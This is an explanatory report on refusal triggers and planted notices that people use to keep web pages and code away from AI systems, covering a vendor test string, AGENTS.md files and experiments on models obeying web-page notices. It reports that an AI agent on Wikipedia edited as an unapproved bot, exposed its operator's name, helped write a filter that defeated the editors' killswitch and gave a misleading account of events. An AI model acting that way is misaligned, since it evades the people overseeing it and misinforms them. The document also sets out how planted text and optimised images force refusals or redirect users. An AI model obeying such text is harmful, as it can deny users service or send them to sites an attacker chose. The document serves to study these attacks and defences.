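# Planting refusal triggers to keep personal data out of AI systems

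## What a refusal is and how outside text can cause one

Some people who publish on the web add text to their pages, or alter their photographs, so that an AI system that reads them will decline to continue. After receiving a great deal of spam written by language models, the blogger Aphyr added a short fixed text to every page of the blog. When a person then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, what was on one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged it. The question was harmless. Aphyr's text had caused the pause, and the person asking had probably never seen it.

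An AI system refuses when it declines or stops a task on safety or policy grounds. A refusal trigger is content that someone other than the system's user places in material to cause a refusal. Whether a trigger can keep personal data out of AI systems depends on where the refusal comes from and what has already happened to the page containing the trigger before the refusal occurs.

### Two sources of a refusal

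Some refusals come from the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual training process in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a huge body of internet text. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on human preferences between answers, partly to curb harmful output. A model trained this way writes a refusal as it writes any other reply, in a sentence or two declining to help. The calling software, which sends requests to the model and displays the replies, receives what looks like a normal answer. Some vendors now mark refusals. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that lets software detect a safety refusal by the model without interpreting the wording.

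Other refusals come from a safety classifier, a separate model that watches inputs or outputs and can stop a response. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic concedes that they sometimes flag ordinary content, such as the long identifiers that programmers' tools assign to each code change, because these resemble attempts to disguise a request. So a page can cause a refusal even if nobody planted a trigger in it.

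When a classifier stops a reply, the developer's software receives a technically successful response with a field giving "refusal" as the reason it stopped, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*. A developer who monitors only for errors will miss it. In place of an answer, the sample reply in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains only a policy category (cyber harm, in this case), a one-line explanation and a count of 412 tokens read and none written. The security researcher Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, noted that in earlier versions a classifier stop came with no refusal message, so the developer had to decide what to tell the user.

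One planted copy is also enough to block the rest of a long conversation, including questions about other things. The software normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the planted text triggers the same refusal each time until someone clears or edits the history.

What users see when a request is blocked has changed over time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, two of the company's strongest models, Anthropic's own apps by default rerun the request on a less capable Claude model and display a notice of the switch. The chat pauses only if the user has turned off switching. Companies that build their own products on Claude have to set up the switch themselves. A trigger that stopped a conversation on Sonnet 4.5 may therefore only cause a change of model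 for someone using Fable 5 or 5.1 to read the same page, provided the second model's safeguards don't also block it.

### From fetch to answer

Suppose a user pastes in the address of a blog post and asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model requests the page and Anthropic's servers retrieve its full text. That text is added to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to generate its answer. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, while a request to summarise it might take 15, so the page's author has written nearly all of the text the model reads before it replies.

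Several details of this path affect a trigger:

- The servers keep copies of pages they have fetched, so the model may read a version from before the trigger was there. Aphyr expected a wait of a few days for this reason.
- A developer can cap how much of a page goes in. A trigger far down a long page may then fall outside the cut.
- In newer versions the model can write a small program that filters the page first and keeps only the relevant parts. A trigger has no bearing on most questions, so such a filter could well drop it.

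If the trigger survives all that, it reaches the model in the same input as the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a traditional database, which can keep commands apart from the data they act on and never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system may still change its verdict by hiding text in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

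This is indirect prompt injection, in which text in a document, page or file changes what a model does when it reads that material for a user. NIST distinguishes it from direct injection because a third party carries it out instead of the user, and notes that the user is often the one harmed. A refusal trigger fits NIST's category of attacks that stop people from getting timely use of a system. NIST refers to the people who carry out these attacks as attackers, an odd word for a blogger who wants to be left alone, but the mechanism is the same.

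Outside text can cause a refusal more simply by triggering a safety classifier. The text doesn't have to pass as the user's, because the classifier is meant to check all text, whoever wrote it. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 that the checks cover search results, files, memory and material from connected services as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

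Developers are trying to make models separate the user's instructions from outside text. They train models to rank those instructions above anything in a document, label outside text, and scan for injections. David C doubts that these measures will ever fully solve the problem, because they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. If he is right, outside text will keep causing some refusals for the foreseeable future, even though a vendor can disable any particular trigger it knows about.

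### Training use and live reading

AI companies use web pages in two ways. Training use means building or updating a model with them. Live reading means a model using them while it answers a question or carries out a task, as in the blog summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate robots to collect training data and to fetch pages for users. OpenAI's GPTBot gathers pages for training, while ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question requires it. A site owner can exclude GPTBot through robots.txt, a file that lists which robots may visit the site. OpenAI warns that those rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit. Anthropic has separate robots for model development, search and fetching pages at a user's direction.

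A refusal trigger acts when a model reads a page to answer a request. A crawler collecting pages for training only copies the text. No model is composing an answer that it could refuse to give, so the trigger is collected with the rest of the page unless someone filters it out. A trigger is therefore essentially no help to someone who mainly worries that a future model will learn their home address. It is more relevant to someone who worries that a stranger will ask an assistant to build a profile of them from their website.

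A page that an assistant reads live during a chat could also end up as training material. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, consumers can allow the company to train on their chats, and it may then keep that data in de-identified form for up to five years. The user gives this permission, and the person whose details are on the page has no say in it.

### What a refusal leaves unprotected

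By the time a refusal happens, the provider's servers have fetched the page, may have cached it, and have passed it to a classifier, a model or both. The 412 tokens in Anthropic's sample reply illustrate this, since the system read the full input before declining to answer. Some refusals come partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, but a user watching the words appear may have read some of it. The calling software can also send the same material to another model, which Anthropic's guide recommends for most categories of refusal.

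A refusal might lengthen the time that personal data is stored, which is the more awkward problem for anyone trying to protect it. Some business customers have an agreement that Anthropic won't store prompts or responses after it replies. Even for them, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. But if the safety systems have flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the contents for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

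It is unclear from Anthropic's published terms whether a chat stopped by a planted trigger counts as flagged in this sense. The notice on Aphyr's screen used the word "flagged", but the retention rule for consumers covers only chats flagged as policy violations, which may be a narrower group. If chats stopped by a trigger do count, a person who plants one to protect their data could cause a copy to be kept on a server for two years when it might otherwise have been deleted within a month.

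Some data from the strongest Claude models is stored regardless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform from June 2026, on the grounds that some misuse is visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read this material, but a flag, among other things, can open it to human review.

### Four kinds of planted content

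The text on Aphyr's blog was a test string, a fixed text that a vendor documents so that developers can trigger a refusal on demand. A refusal can cut off a response mid-sentence, and the string lets developers check that their software handles this without writing a request that really breaks the rules. Anthropic's string stopped a response in the same way as its safety classifiers. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only where the web page formatted it as code, and Claude seemed to ignore it in ordinary paragraphs. It also affected only Anthropic's models and was easy to filter out because it never changed. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the effect as of May 2026.

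Text about an alarming subject can trigger the same safeguards because it resembles what they are meant to catch. The clearest example is a malicious script described in ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), which a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group inserted a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect when the script ran, but the group hoped an AI scanner would refuse at that point and never reach the harmful code below. ESET, a security company, gives no figure for how often this worked. Such a passage can trigger a classifier, the model's own trained caution, or neither, and the result will differ between models because vendors tune safeguards separately for each one. A refusal can also cost whoever is using the model money. Anthropic charges for refusals in its biology category even when the model has written nothing, but waives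 the charge for those in its cyber category.

A written notice forbidding AI use contains nothing dangerous, so there is no obvious reason for a classifier to flag it. When such a notice works, it is because the model follows a stated policy. NIST describes a similar technique, in which injected text says that a model is not permitted to use some function, such as web search. Researchers have shown that this can disable the function. But developers are training models to disregard instructions found in untrusted material, and the better that training gets, the less likely models will be to obey a notice. A model might still treat the notice as information about what its writer wants, but the outcome then depends on how much weight the developer wants such wishes to carry against the user's request.

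A program can also optimise an image or a text to trigger a refusal, without relying on a request or a policy. It makes small alterations, measures whether each one makes a refusal more likely, keeps those that do, and repeats the process many times. An altered photograph may look the same to a human, and nothing in it calls for a refusal, but the model still produces the words of one. The output resembles a safety decision even though no safety mechanism produced it. NIST describes the equivalent for text, in which an automated search finds strings that make a model carry out injected instructions. Some of these strings survive when a system splits a document into pieces and filters them. The search is easiest for someone who has the model's parameters, which are public for open-weight models (those that anyone can download, run and alter). Someone without the parameters has to work from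 the model's replies, or develop the change on one model and hope that it also works on another.

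## Anthropic's test string on blogs, in code and on a Wikipedia talk page

In September 2025, Anthropic's developer guide offered the test string as a way to trigger a refusal every time, so that developers could check that their software handled it. Antivirus software has a much older equivalent, the EICAR test file, a harmless text file that scanners deliberately treat as malware so that people can test them without using a real virus.

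Anthropic wrote its instructions for developers typing the string into their own prompts, but the string also worked when it arrived inside a web page or a file. By 22 January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, had noticed that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what the string was seemed to be enough to stop it. Moratti expected people to put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or on web pages to break scrapers that send the pages they collect to Claude. Frichette lists a case of malware that did use it. Frichette also mentions a second documented string, meant for testing a different feature. In limited tests across several models, that string didn't reliably work as documented.

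### Aphyr's tests

Aphyr's post on the string is undated. Its screenshot shows Sonnet 4.5, so the post was written in autumn 2025 or later. It was probably written around the same time as Moratti's, though this is a guess based on the surrounding discussion.

Aphyr added the test string to reduce spam, not to protect personal data. The blog's comment form already required commenters to click an emailed link, and a person reviewed every comment. The form also had a box that only computers were supposed to fill in, to catch programs that completed every field. The test string extended this kind of trap to language models, but it could only help against spammers whose software had Claude read the page first. Aphyr gives no figures for spam before and after adding it.

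Cached pages made it hard to check whether the string worked, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page while reporting that it was downloading the page. Aphyr avoided this by creating test pages at addresses Claude had never visited.

One reader who had tried the string on several websites without success learned from the post that it worked only in text formatted as code, and not, for instance, in a page's headers. Aphyr doesn't explain why. The software that converts web pages into plain text for a model may often add characters around punctuation in ordinary paragraphs but copy code exactly. If the string works only on an exact match, those added characters would stop it from working.

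Commenters on the post anticipated much of what followed. Tim McCormack asked whether scattering the string through code repositories might make Claude refuse to work with them. Aphyr thought so and was inclined to try it. Another reader was annoyed that the post would lead someone to release a filter, and Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the behaviour secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from its documentation. Relma Black predicted that Anthropic would do that within about two days.

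### Copies in code repositories

Programmers were already writing notices to AI systems before this. Many software projects now have a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers tell coding agents how to build and test the code. In August 2025, Liminix's *AGENTS.md* (2025) instead instructed language models to refuse any help with the project, from writing code to planning. It contained no test string, so it could work only if models followed the instruction.

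The no-agents.md initiative made such notices easy to copy. According to its description, *A project to reject AI agents via AGENTS.md*, a developer places a ready-made AGENTS.md file in the top folder of a repository. The project also offers an optional file for Claude because, its authors say, Anthropic doesn't respect the AGENTS.md convention. They hope the method helps and say it "also feels good", but they don't expect it to be airtight.

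Two plugins for DokuWiki, an open-source wiki program, show what adopters got. One includes no-agents.md's *Do not engage*, a long notice that bars agents from using the repository to answer questions and from training on it, among other things. The notice also contains an instruction for models to put it above anything their users ask. Developers train models to disregard this sort of instruction when it comes from outside material.

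The other plugin has a much shorter no-agents.md file, a spoof development process with the test string inside a counting puzzle. A human would read it as a joke, but in early 2026 just loading the file should have ended a Claude session, whatever else it said. The main weakness of the written notice is that a model can read it and carry on. The string made up for this, but only for Anthropic's models and only when they read the file live.

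People also looked for equivalents that worked on other models. In February 2026, someone building an anti-AI feature for a personal project asked a programming forum for short phrases that would make various agents refuse, noting that Anthropic had a hard-coded one but most others didn't. Commenters suggested political topics that Chinese developers censor, requests for help with violence, and a public collection of harmful requests. One person objected that a real equivalent would have to come from a vendor's engineers and that there was almost no chance of guessing one. Nobody posted test results. Most of the suggestions were alarming text that might not trigger a safeguard, and a maintainer would have to be comfortable keeping it in their project.

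Nobody seems to have published a count of the sites or repositories that carried Anthropic's string, so the evidence that its use grew comes from examples. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because a search for the string would also find documentation, security warnings and the code of filters written to remove it. Some people who planted the string weren't sure it did anything, including a programmer who added it to a plugin for the Sublime Text editor and wrote that they had no clue whether it was useful.

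Aphyr wanted less spam, and the repository owners wanted agents to leave their projects alone, so none of these examples is mainly about personal data. A blogger with a home address on an old page could have used the same string, but there is little evidence in the known cases of how often anyone did.

### The agent on Wikipedia

The best-documented use of the string was on Wikipedia in March 2026. An AI agent called Tom ran an account, TomWikiAssist, that had been editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and had created several new ones. Tom used Claude to choose and edit articles without a person approving each change. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, names OpenClaw as the software that ran the agent. The agent's own posts name NanoClaw, and the later dispute over its code also concerns NanoClaw.

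Volunteers who check new articles flagged the account on 6 March. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. The next day Tom (2026), in *Being Flagged*, called the warning reasonable and argued that disclosure lets people know what produced the work they are checking. The edits were still not permitted after the disclosure, because Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch and the account was running an unapproved bot.

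An editor then placed the test string on the account's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave messages for one another. According to The Wikipedian, the string silenced the bot. Another editor formally blocked the account.

In *The Refusal String Attack*, Tom describes the same event from the agent's side. A scheduled task fetched the talk page at intervals, and each time the session ended without an error message or any record of where the program had failed. From outside, the stop looked the same as a timeout, a rate limit or a bug, and finding the cause took twelve hours.

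The first clue, usage policy violations in the logs, wrongly suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. Its work on Wikipedia seemed the most likely cause. The agent and its operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, removed that goal, but the sessions kept failing.

Anthropic's published terms don't make clear whether it keeps a conversation for longer after a planted trigger stops it. In those log entries, the agent's software recorded the stops as policy violations. That makes it somewhat more likely that Anthropic's systems treated them the same way, but a customer's log doesn't prove what happened on Anthropic's servers.

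### How one copy kept breaking the agent

According to Tom, earlier runs had contaminated the saved context, the record of previous work that the software loads back into the model. Removing the Wikipedia goal should have stopped the agent from fetching the page again, but it did not clear that record. Jacobs changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and he cleared the old context.

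The refusals probably happen in this sequence. On the first run, the agent fetches the talk page, its software adds the text to the record, and the model refuses. On the next run, the software loads that record before doing anything else, which puts the string in the input, so the model refuses again even though the agent hasn't visited Wikipedia again. By then, deleting the original message from the talk page would make no difference.

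An ordinary chat can get stuck in the same way. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the entire history. With an agent, that turn can be hard to identify because the offending text may be in the middle of a long page the agent fetched several steps earlier. Software that drops only the user's latest message will leave that text in place.

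Shared systems are more exposed. Frichette's examples are a chat in which several people contribute to one history and a chatbot that searches a company's support tickets or wiki pages. Clearing the chatbot's conversation helps only until another search returns the same document.

Frichette also describes uses other than protecting one's own material. A customer could force refusals in their own sessions to evade an automated compliance check. Since the string affected only Claude, an attacker could also learn from a refusal that a product was using Claude.

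### The second attempt

Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked on the talk page what the agent was for. A day later, the agent posted a long answer that named its alleged operator. (Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages.) An editor planted the string again, and this time the agent kept writing. According to The Wikipedian, the editor whom the agent had accused of misconduct searched the software's public change history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

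Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the killswitch didn't work, which is true only of the second attempt. The confusion probably goes back to Tom (2026), *The Interrogation*, a post of 12 March that says an editor posted the string twice with no effect on the agent's responses. The post leaves out the dead sessions, which the agent's other account describes in detail. The Wikipedian also reports that the first attempt silenced the agent, so the first string almost certainly did stop it.

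A proposed change to NanoClaw's code contains another doubtful claim. In *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, submitted on 13 March, the agent clawtom (2026) offered a filter for web pages and said it had caught the string on Wikipedia. A reviewer found that the filter had no effect because it returned the cleaned text under the wrong field names. The surrounding software silently ignored that text and passed the original page to the model.

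If that was the same code, it can't have protected the agent. Jacobs's separate change to the main program is a better explanation. The agent corrected the field names the next day. That update lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models the string was meant to stop, as a co-author, so the model seems to have helped write the filter against the string.

These errors matter because the twelve-hour search is known only from the agent's own writing. The outline is credible because it fits both Anthropic's documentation and The Wikipedian's account, but the exact figure comes from a language model's account of itself. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported on the agent's angry blog posts. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

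### Was it an opt-out?

It is hard to call the Wikipedia case opting out. Aphyr put the string on a personal blog, where it applied to Aphyr's own writing. The Wikipedia editor put it on a shared page to stop a particular agent that belonged to someone else, and no text on the page needed keeping from an AI system. Tom makes a related point about the comparison with EICAR, noting that people run that file on their own scanners, whereas here another person had left the string where the agent would read it.

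The editor had a decent case for acting. The agent was breaking the site's rules, and volunteers have to spend their own time dealing with bad articles. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor quoted in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), worried that an agent can run "wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than any human editor. The first string was also posted before the formal block, when the agent could still edit articles. It was a quick emergency measure and, as far as anyone has reported, harmed nothing beyond the agent's own sessions.

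The second attempt is harder to defend on those grounds. By then the account could write only on its own talk page, and it was writing there because an editor had asked it a question. The agent complained of "targeted interference" with its ability to take part in the discussion and asked an uninvolved editor to take the matter further. An administrator then ended the exchange by removing the account's access to the talk page. It is doubtful that an AI agent can suffer harassment, but the string did interfere with a conversation that another editor had started, and stopping that conversation would have made it harder to find out who was responsible for the account.

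The string was also a risk to bystanders, since anyone who asked Claude to summarise the public talk page would have run into it. The Wikipedian's article used Claude Opus 4.6 to help analyse long talk pages, the kind of harmless reading that a planted string interrupts. It doesn't mention any trouble with the string.

The personal data most clearly at stake was Jacobs's full name, which the agent volunteered when an editor had asked only what the agent was for. The Wikipedian points out that this may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing users' identities, and that it is unclear whom to hold responsible when software makes the disclosure. The string could stop Claude from reading the page but couldn't remove the name.

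Jacobs objected to the string and to the efforts to identify him, and called the ban an overreaction. In an interview with Nieman Lab, cited by Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he described the editors as "quite disoriented and terrified".

Wikipedia's editors had been discussing agents since mid-February, before this one appeared. By the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, the thread had more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others answered that an agent can edit at a human pace and so never look like a bot. One editor thought it made no practical difference whether TomWikiAssist was a real agent or a person pretending to be one, since the response would be the same. But it would have mattered for the test string, because a person typing into Wikipedia would just have seen an odd line of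 text.

On 20 March the English-language Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline against using language models to write or rewrite article content, with exceptions for translation and for suggested edits to an editor's own prose. Beutler Ink gives the vote as 40 to 2 and says this agent wasn't the reason for the change. As reported, the guideline concerns article text and doesn't settle whether editors may plant strings against agents. By then another suspected agent had appeared under the account HermeneuticMind, and editors stopped it with an ordinary block.

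### How the string stopped working

The string never changed, so agent developers could defeat it with a few lines of code. Clawdbot, an open-source assistant later renamed OpenClaw, already had code that broke up the string in a user's message before sending the message to Anthropic. According to a comment in the code, the purpose was to keep the string out of saved transcripts. The code handled only the user's message, so it apparently would have missed a copy of the string on a page the assistant fetched.

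The filter proposed for NanoClaw was aimed at that gap. The corrected version still matched only the known string, regardless of capitalization. The reviewer had warned that small changes to the text could get past an exact match, but a changed string would probably not have triggered Anthropic's refusal either. The proposal was still awaiting approval after the correction, so whatever protection Jacobs had given his own agent, other people running NanoClaw didn't necessarily have the filter.

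Anthropic then switched the behaviour off for everyone, by May 2026 according to Frichette. Scattered user reports are consistent with this. One programmer who tried the string on Opus 4.7 found that the model kept responding and could even repeat the string. Another had seen it in many hacking-contest puzzles, whose setters hoped it would stop AI systems from solving them, and said it had no effect on the models.

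By 13 May Anthropic had also removed the string from its documentation page on refusals. It was still absent in November 2026, by which time Anthropic had rewritten much of the page. Removing the string from the page wouldn't by itself have disabled it, so disabling it was a separate change, and it isn't clear which came first. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced or explained either change. The obvious reason for both is the misuse. Frichette had described the problem as a risk in how companies connect Claude to untrusted text, not as a flaw in Claude itself, but even on that view, disabling one string was easier than waiting for every developer to filter it.

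The string worked for about four months after Moratti's post in January, rather than Relma Black's two days. People who planted it during that time got no notice when it stopped working. A blog that still carries it looks the same as before, so the owner would have to ask Claude about one of their own pages to find out.

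## Notices on personal web pages that ask AI systems not to answer

People who don't want AI systems to pass on what is on their homepage can say so on the page itself. Such a notice has some advantages over Anthropic's test string, since no vendor can switch it off with a single change and any model that reads the page could in principle follow it. The page also stays in search results. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), site owners often hesitate to block AI search tools they don't want using their pages, because they still want search engines to list the site.

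*Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (Zhong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the most detailed test of these notices. Its stated aim is to protect intellectual property, but its test pages include personal homepages and its notices cite privacy as well as copyright. The right wording took OpenAI's GPT-4o from never refusing to refusing almost every time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the evidence from 2026 is much more mixed.

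### The page owner against the questioner

Zhong and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the page's owner, who controls its source code, and an AI system that tries to answer its user's question as fully as it can. They call the AI system the attacker, though they accept that it may cause harm inadvertently. The owner can't see inside the model and doesn't know what users will ask. But a browser displays only part of a page's code, so the owner can add text for machines without changing what human visitors see.

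The owner may have one of three goals:

- Refusal, where the model reveals nothing of substance about the page.
- Partial disclosure, where it gives only the facts the owner allows, such as an academic's name, post and research interests.
- Redirection, where it sends the user to another address that the owner has chosen.

In mathematical terms, the owner looks for the notice z that solves

min_z max_q E[J(r, v)]

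Here q is the user's question, r is the model's reply and v is the page as a visitor sees it. J scores how badly the reply misses the owner's goal, and E averages over the different replies a model might give. For refusal, J is the similarity between the reply and the visible page. For the other two goals, J falls as the reply gets closer to the permitted facts or the chosen address. The owner assumes a user will ask the most damaging question possible (the "max") and chooses the notice that minimizes the damage from it (the "min"). The notice must leave v unchanged.

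Nobody can solve this directly without access to the model, so the researchers approximated it by trial and error:

1. A person or a language model writes questions designed to extract as much as possible from the page.
2. The target model fetches the page and answers.
3. A second model (Claude Sonnet 4 in these tests) reads the answer and writes a better notice.
4. The new notice goes on the page, and the process starts again.

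The three notices increase in strength. The plain notice makes a general privacy and copyright claim and forbids AI systems from sharing the content. The scripted notice also supplies the reply the model should give. The strict notice adds repetition and tells the model to keep refusing if the user objects.

### Results for a single question

In their May 2025 preprint, Zhong and colleagues used ten invented websites, some of them homepages of people who don't exist, and two real homepages whose owners had agreed. They hosted the invented sites on GitHub Pages and Heroku, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini and Baidu's ERNIE ten questions about each site. The version published that November adds OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3. It lists fifteen invented sites but still describes each result as an average over twelve sites.

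These are the published refusal rates on GitHub pages:

| Model | Plain notice | Scripted notice | Scripted notice, user insists | Strict notice, user insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97% | 34.5% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 100% | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gemini | 0% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 96% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0% | 70% | 56% | 70% |

The plain notice almost never worked, although it stated the owner's wishes as clearly as the scripted one. This fits an earlier study, *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024), which used 43,200 simulated queries and found that many popular models ignored copyright notices in the text they were given.

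The large improvement came from giving the model a line to say, so GPT-4o was probably following an instruction it found on the page, with little regard for privacy as such. The redirection results support this interpretation. With the scripted notice, GPT-4o sent users to the owner's chosen address 93% of the time on GitHub and 100% on Heroku. A scammer could use the same technique to send people to a fake site, and, as acknowledged in the published paper, it could mislead users or conceal malicious content. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to stop models from obeying such text, whatever they think of the owners' privacy.

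Partial disclosure is probably the most useful goal for a personal homepage, since most people who publish one want others to know at least their name and job. On GitHub, GPT-4o gave only the permitted facts 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 81% of the time.

### When the user insists

In follow-up tests, a simulated user responded to refusals by telling the model to ignore the site's policy or to say more anyway. On GitHub pages, GPT-4o kept refusing in 34.5% of cases with the scripted notice and in about 90% with the strict one. The rate for o4-mini rose from 6% to 96%. ERNIE's rose only from 56% to 70%, and on GitHub pages it gave in to the user every time when the goal was partial disclosure or redirection, whichever notice the page carried.

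The exact figures aren't very reliable. The paper reports the same result as 34.5% in its main text and 56.3% in its appendix. The hosting service also seems to have mattered a great deal. With the scripted notice, GPT-4o kept refusing 96.9% of the time on Heroku, nearly three times the GitHub rate, while GPT-4o mini kept refusing somewhat less often on Heroku than on GitHub. These differences may come from how the software fetched and processed the pages, since a hosting service seems unlikely to affect how a model weighs its user's wishes against a notice. The finding that the strict notice works at least as well as the scripted one is more reliable, because it held in every comparison the paper reports.

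The strict notice works only if a model follows a stranger's web page over its own user, which developers train models not to do. A determined user can also easily get around any wording by copying the page's text into the chat without the notice.

### Position, format and robots.txt

The notice worked up to 100% of the time when it was at the top of the page. In the middle, the rate fell to 15% for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-4o mini, and at the bottom to 5% and 10%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to text they read early. Some fetching software passes on only the first part of a page, which could also explain the drop, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the notice would be less useful to someone who doesn't control the page their details are on. For example, a person who can edit only their own entry in a staff directory usually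 can't put anything at the top.

Models also differed in which parts of the page's code they used. Gemini followed 87% of notices in the body of the page and none in the metadata, the part of the code that describes the page to machines. The two GPT models followed most notices in either place. A page owner would need to know how each assistant processes a page, and a vendor can change that without telling anyone.

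The researchers compared the scripted notice with a robots.txt file that named three of OpenAI's robots, including the one that visits pages at a user's request. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as one group. The other group was the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Models | Site | robots.txt | Scripted notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Real | 52.4% | 85% |
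| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Invented | 0% | 95.1% |
| o3 and o4-mini | Real | 22.7% | 82.5% |
| o3 and o4-mini | Invented | 0% | 61.6% |

The notice did better in every case. The paper doesn't explain why robots.txt failed completely on the invented sites, so that part of the comparison deserves some caution.

The 61.6% figure might mean that a reasoning model is more likely to notice that an instruction didn't come from its user. But in the same paper, o4-mini on its own refused 94% of the time on GitHub and 100% on Heroku, so either o3 did far worse or the two sets of tests differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

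### How far the 2025 results can be trusted

The samples were small. Each figure is supposedly an average over 120 attempts, but 97% isn't a possible result (116 refusals would be 96.7% and 117 would be 97.5%), so some results probably came from fewer usable attempts. Only two of the sites were real, and the Gemini figures in the preprint come only from those two, because Gemini couldn't open the invented ones.

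Gemini's refusals are also hard to interpret. Even without a notice, it tended to decline when the user asked it to "retrieve" a page and to answer when the user said "tell me about" it. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's training. But in the example they show, Gemini replied that it could not browse specific sites, which differs from declining on policy grounds. Some refusals that seem to result from a notice may therefore have been failures to load the page.

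Another limitation of the invented sites is that the fictional people on them appear nowhere else on the web. An assistant that declines to use a real person's homepage may find the same facts in a staff directory, a conference programme or an old news article, which the notice doesn't affect. The tests measured whether a model withheld the contents of a particular page, which is easier than keeping a person's details out of its answers.

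### Planted text on the web in 2026

By 2026 a fair number of sites carried instructions for AI systems not to crawl them. Google found many of these when it searched a large public archive of web pages for planted instructions. A more aggressive version lured AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google counted both kinds as prompt injections, along with pranks and attempts to promote a business.

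*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,141 pieces of planted text intended to restrict the use of personal information, spread over 1,501 hosts (roughly, separate websites). The practice is rarer than these counts suggest. In the researchers' broad crawl of the web, only 285 of 24.8 million hosts had planted instructions of any kind, so at least 1,200 of the 1,501 hosts must have come from two internet-scanning services, which the researchers searched specifically for known phrases. A single template, which tells the model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, was copied across 1,018 hosts.

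However, the search would have missed many polite notices, because it looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. A polite request on a homepage for AI systems not to repeat the owner's address probably wouldn't have matched.

### Whether newer models still obey

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment on current assistants. Several 2026 studies tested something similar, and their results varied widely with the wording of the planted text and what the user wanted.

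Khodayari and colleagues found the lowest rates of models following planted text. They took 100 distinct planted texts from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every reply by hand. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the planted text in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. The smallest open-weight models followed it in 4.2% of runs. Across all the models, the rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers stripped out the page's code and left only plain text, which removed the clues that someone had hidden the instruction from human readers.

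The 0.6% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 97%, because most of the planted texts were crude. About 99% tried to replace the model's task, and many, such as orders to print random numbers or delete files, had nothing to do with protecting data. The closed models often recognised the planted text, pointing it out in a quarter of their runs. The study is good evidence that crude commands in a web page no longer work on strong models, but much weaker evidence about a calm notice with a ready-made reply.

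*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) found much higher compliance. It tested whether models would follow an instruction in a document to include a particular marker in their answers, so that a teacher could recognise copied work. Claude, Gemini and Grok included the marker in every trial. The latest GPT-5 models never did, apparently because OpenAI's software removed the planted text before it reached the model. Earlier GPT-4 models had followed the instruction.

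These models might not have obeyed a privacy notice, because a refusal defeats the purpose of the user's request, while adding a marker does the user no harm. Still, the result shows that models in 2026 did not generally ignore instructions in documents. It also shows that a vendor can make some planted text ineffective without retraining the model.

### Notices that cite the law

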